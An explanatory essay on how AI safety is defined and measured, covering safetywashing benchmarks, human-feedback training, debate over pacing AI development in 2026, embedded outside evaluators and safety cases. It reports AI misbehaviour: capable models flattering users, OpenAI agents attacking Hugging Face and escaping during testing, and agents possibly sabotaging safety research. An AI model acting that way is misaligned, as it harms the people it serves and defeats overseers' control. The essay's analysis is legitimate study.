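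A language model applied the label to the conference papers based on their titles and abstracts. An author can therefore change whether a paper is counted in the statistics by adding or deleting a sentence about misaligned AI in the abstract.

Grants can encourage researchers to relabel existing work. Suppose a researcher has spent five years on tricking image classifiers and reads that a funder wants work on attacks against advanced AI. She could change what she studies, or just rewrite the introduction to her next paper. If she only rewrites the introduction, the funder will see the field grow by one person, though her research hasn't changed.

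### Measuring safetywashing

Companies have a stronger reason than academics to stretch the label. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether models that do better on tests of general ability also do better on tests of safety. If so, a company could raise its safety score just by training a bigger model, and pass off that ordinary improvement as progress in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on about a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which gave one number per model. That number captured about 71% of the variation between the models, so a model that was good at one test was usually good at the others.

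Next they ranked the models by this capability score and by each safety test, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly reversed rankings give minus 100%. If five models rank in the same order on capability and on a safety test, except that the last two are swapped, the correlation is 90%. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

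| Test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
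| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids doing harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply agree with the user | −66.8% |

The first four tests measure almost nothing about safety that a test of general ability wouldn't. The negative figures are more worrying because they mean that more capable models behaved worse. More capable models were better at recognising right and wrong, but they were also more likely to flatter.

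Even the choice of formula can change what a benchmark measures. Suppose it rains in a town on 70% of days. One forecaster says "70%" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 70% of those days, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Another forecaster says "90%" before every wet day and "10%" before every dry one. His calibration is worse, because he is always 10 points too cautious. The Brier score averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. He gets 0.01 and she gets 0.21, mostly because he can tell when it will rain. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had only 20.1%.

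Based on these results, they propose defining AI safety in machine learning as a set of research goals that can be measured separately from general gains in capability. This definition would exclude much of what companies call safety, and it has the advantage that people can check whether work meets it.

A low correlation doesn't make a test good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test that scored models by coin flips would have a correlation near zero. And a high correlation across different models doesn't show that a particular technique is useless. Researchers chose GPQA's questions, for example, for experiments in which people supervise a model that knows more than they do. The 77.7% figure describes how well models answer the questions by themselves, not how well supervisors get true answers from them. Ren and colleagues are right that a company shouldn't advertise its GPQA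 score as progress in safety, but researchers can still use the questions to study supervision.

Companies now routinely report GPQA scores as evidence of scientific reasoning, which is what Ren and colleagues said the test measured. Fearnley and Habli have since taken up the idea of safetywashing in the dispute over definitions, as have Harding and Kirk-Giannini. The percentages come from models released by mid-2024, so someone would have to repeat the measurements on current models before relying on them.

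### Training that served safety and sales

Training from human feedback is the hardest case for separating safety work from product work. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. Their motive was largely safety. Nobody can write a formula for a good backflip, let alone for good behaviour, so they wanted a way for a machine to learn a goal that people can recognise but can't specify.

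Five years later, OpenAI used the method on language models, and it became one of the most profitable ideas to come from safety research. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without the training.

Ren and colleagues report the argument that much of this is "business alignment", because the preferences are mostly about code, summaries and copy-editing. Raters like clever answers, so a model that learns to please them will seem more capable. They also tend to like answers that agree with them, which may be one source of the flattery in the table.

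The method can still be useful for safety, since the same training teaches models to refuse to help with bombs. A technique can also be both profitable and necessary, like brakes on a car. But companies will develop a profitable technique whether or not anyone funds it as safety research, so a charity that wants to reduce danger should usually spend its money elsewhere.

The two-sided definition makes this harder to sort out, because it counts benefit as part of the goal. A company can say that a more useful model brings the excellent outcome closer. Taken strictly, the definition supports that claim only for systems smarter than people, but a company trying to build such a system could describe nearly everything it does as a step towards it.

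### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics from AI ethics have long argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis later. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or promoted its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

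Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, people were much more worried about these problems than about extinction. In a statement from his employer, the University of Zurich, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence about how a few headlines affect readers' opinions, but not about whether years of coverage have the same effect. More importantly, someone can rate their worry about both bias and extinction at nine out of ten, but a minister with ten million pounds can't give ten million to each, and a parliamentary committee can't spend the same afternoon on both. The critics' complaint was largely about money, staff and legislation, where more for one subject can mean less for another. To test that, researchers would have to follow budgets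 and bills, and find out what funders would have done otherwise. For example, a technology company that started funding extinction research might have taken the money from its ethics team or from its advertising.

Some evidence suggests that people who fear extinction from AI would be more persuasive if they talked about other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public pressure. In their message tests, concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they have a practical interest in getting this right. If their conclusion is correct, even a group that uses the narrowest definition of AI safety may have reason to campaign on the broadest one.

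### Slowing down joins the list

Until recently, most people at AI companies didn't count slowing down as safety work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in an open letter. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

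Many of his colleagues and competitors had changed their minds by the summer of 2026. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The version that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI progress.

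The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of those he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause. Most signatures came from a few companies. One tally found 546 at Anthropic, or nearly 10% of its staff, compared with 3.3% of staff at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. These shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

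Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too soft. It opens by saying that AI could help create a far better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately, without first describing how it could improve people's commutes. thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the wording, arguing that a blunter statement would have had fewer signatures.

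In early September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state laws on advanced AI went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to work together on pacing, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei's essay followed the same month. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of this kind could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

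Events changed what these people thought was urgent, but none of them had adopted a new definition of AI safety. Slowing down came to be seen as safety work because influential people in the field had started to argue for it.

The two-sided definition affects how one judges a delay to advanced AI because it includes the benefits lost by waiting, which a definition concerned only with avoiding disaster leaves out. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would prevent ten million deaths a year. Delaying it by a year would then mean ten million more deaths. On a simple count of the eight billion people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of alignment research would cut the risk from 20% to 15% would readily accept the delay, while someone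 who puts the whole risk at 0.1% would reject it.

### Outsiders inside the company

Slowing down together requires a way to check that nobody is cheating. Amodei proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can see how it trains its models as well as test the finished product. Government supervisors already work alongside staff at banks in a similar way. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

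By mid-October, six employees of METR had desks, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needed permission to publish.

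The arrangement is new and has obvious weaknesses. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also choose who evaluates them. In December, thezvi concluded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were doing something useful but not giving the full employee-like access they had promised. Outsiders still had more access than a year earlier.

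### Containment, safety cases and AI researchers

In its disclosure about the attack on Hugging Face, which Nolan quotes, OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Securing a model used to be mainly a defence against theft, but it is now also a defence against the model itself. Much of the equipment is the same for both purposes, so people who fear misuse and people who fear an AI indifferent to humans can support the same security measures. They disagree about how long those measures will work. Soares asked what use security measures would be once machines were improving themselves beyond human ability.

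The same difficulty affects safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to show that a system is acceptably safe. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues, including David Krueger, described four arguments a developer might make about an advanced model: that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, that it wouldn't try to cause one even if the safeguards failed, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. As models become more capable, the first argument stops holding and then the second, and developers have to rely on evidence about the model's goals. So even a company that only cares about passing its next safety review will eventually need the research that people who fear an indifferent AI have long asked for.

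Amodei (2026) wants the law to require something close to this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier generally. thezvi likes the risk assessments but doubts that a regulator could stop a determined company from gaming them. He says Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy a Californian law and keeps a separate policy of its own.

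The developers also hope that AI will do much of the safety research. One reader whom thezvi quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment and interpretability researchers he knew. He now thinks six extra months could achieve a lot.

Agents also speed up the researchers building superintelligence. Suppose it takes ten years of work to make a superintelligence safe and five years to build one. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times faster, the superintelligence arrives in six months, when the safety work is only half done. Whether the safety work finishes in time depends only on the relative speed of the two. If a slowdown then halved the speed of the building work and left the safety work alone, both would be finished after a year. People would also have to check the agents' results, and an agent that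 didn't share their goals might do the research slightly wrong on purpose. Krueger called it "insane" to let AI improve itself and give it control before anyone knows that it is aligned.

### Those who don't want to slow down

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, a country that slows down gives a rival the most important technology of the century, and no gain in safety makes up for that. People who think the rival would also be more careless can argue for moving fast on safety grounds.

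Chinese state media objected for nearly the opposite reason. The *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. Amodei gave it some grounds for this, since he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder what China would gain from the deal. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development.

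Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call for pacing but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies might instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against misuse but would do little about a system that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

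Others distrust the people asking. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay, and Alberto notes that some readers took it for marketing. A leading company could also gain from rules that stop others from catching up. These are reasons to want outside checks on any agreement, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. Even some signers of the July statement worry about going too far. One OpenAI employee promised to fight a permanent pause because he wants AI to help eliminate disease.

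Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", which combines two objections. thezvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Better ways of verifying an agreement might persuade someone who wants such a pause but worries about enforcement, but not someone who thinks the benefits of AI are worth the remaining risk.
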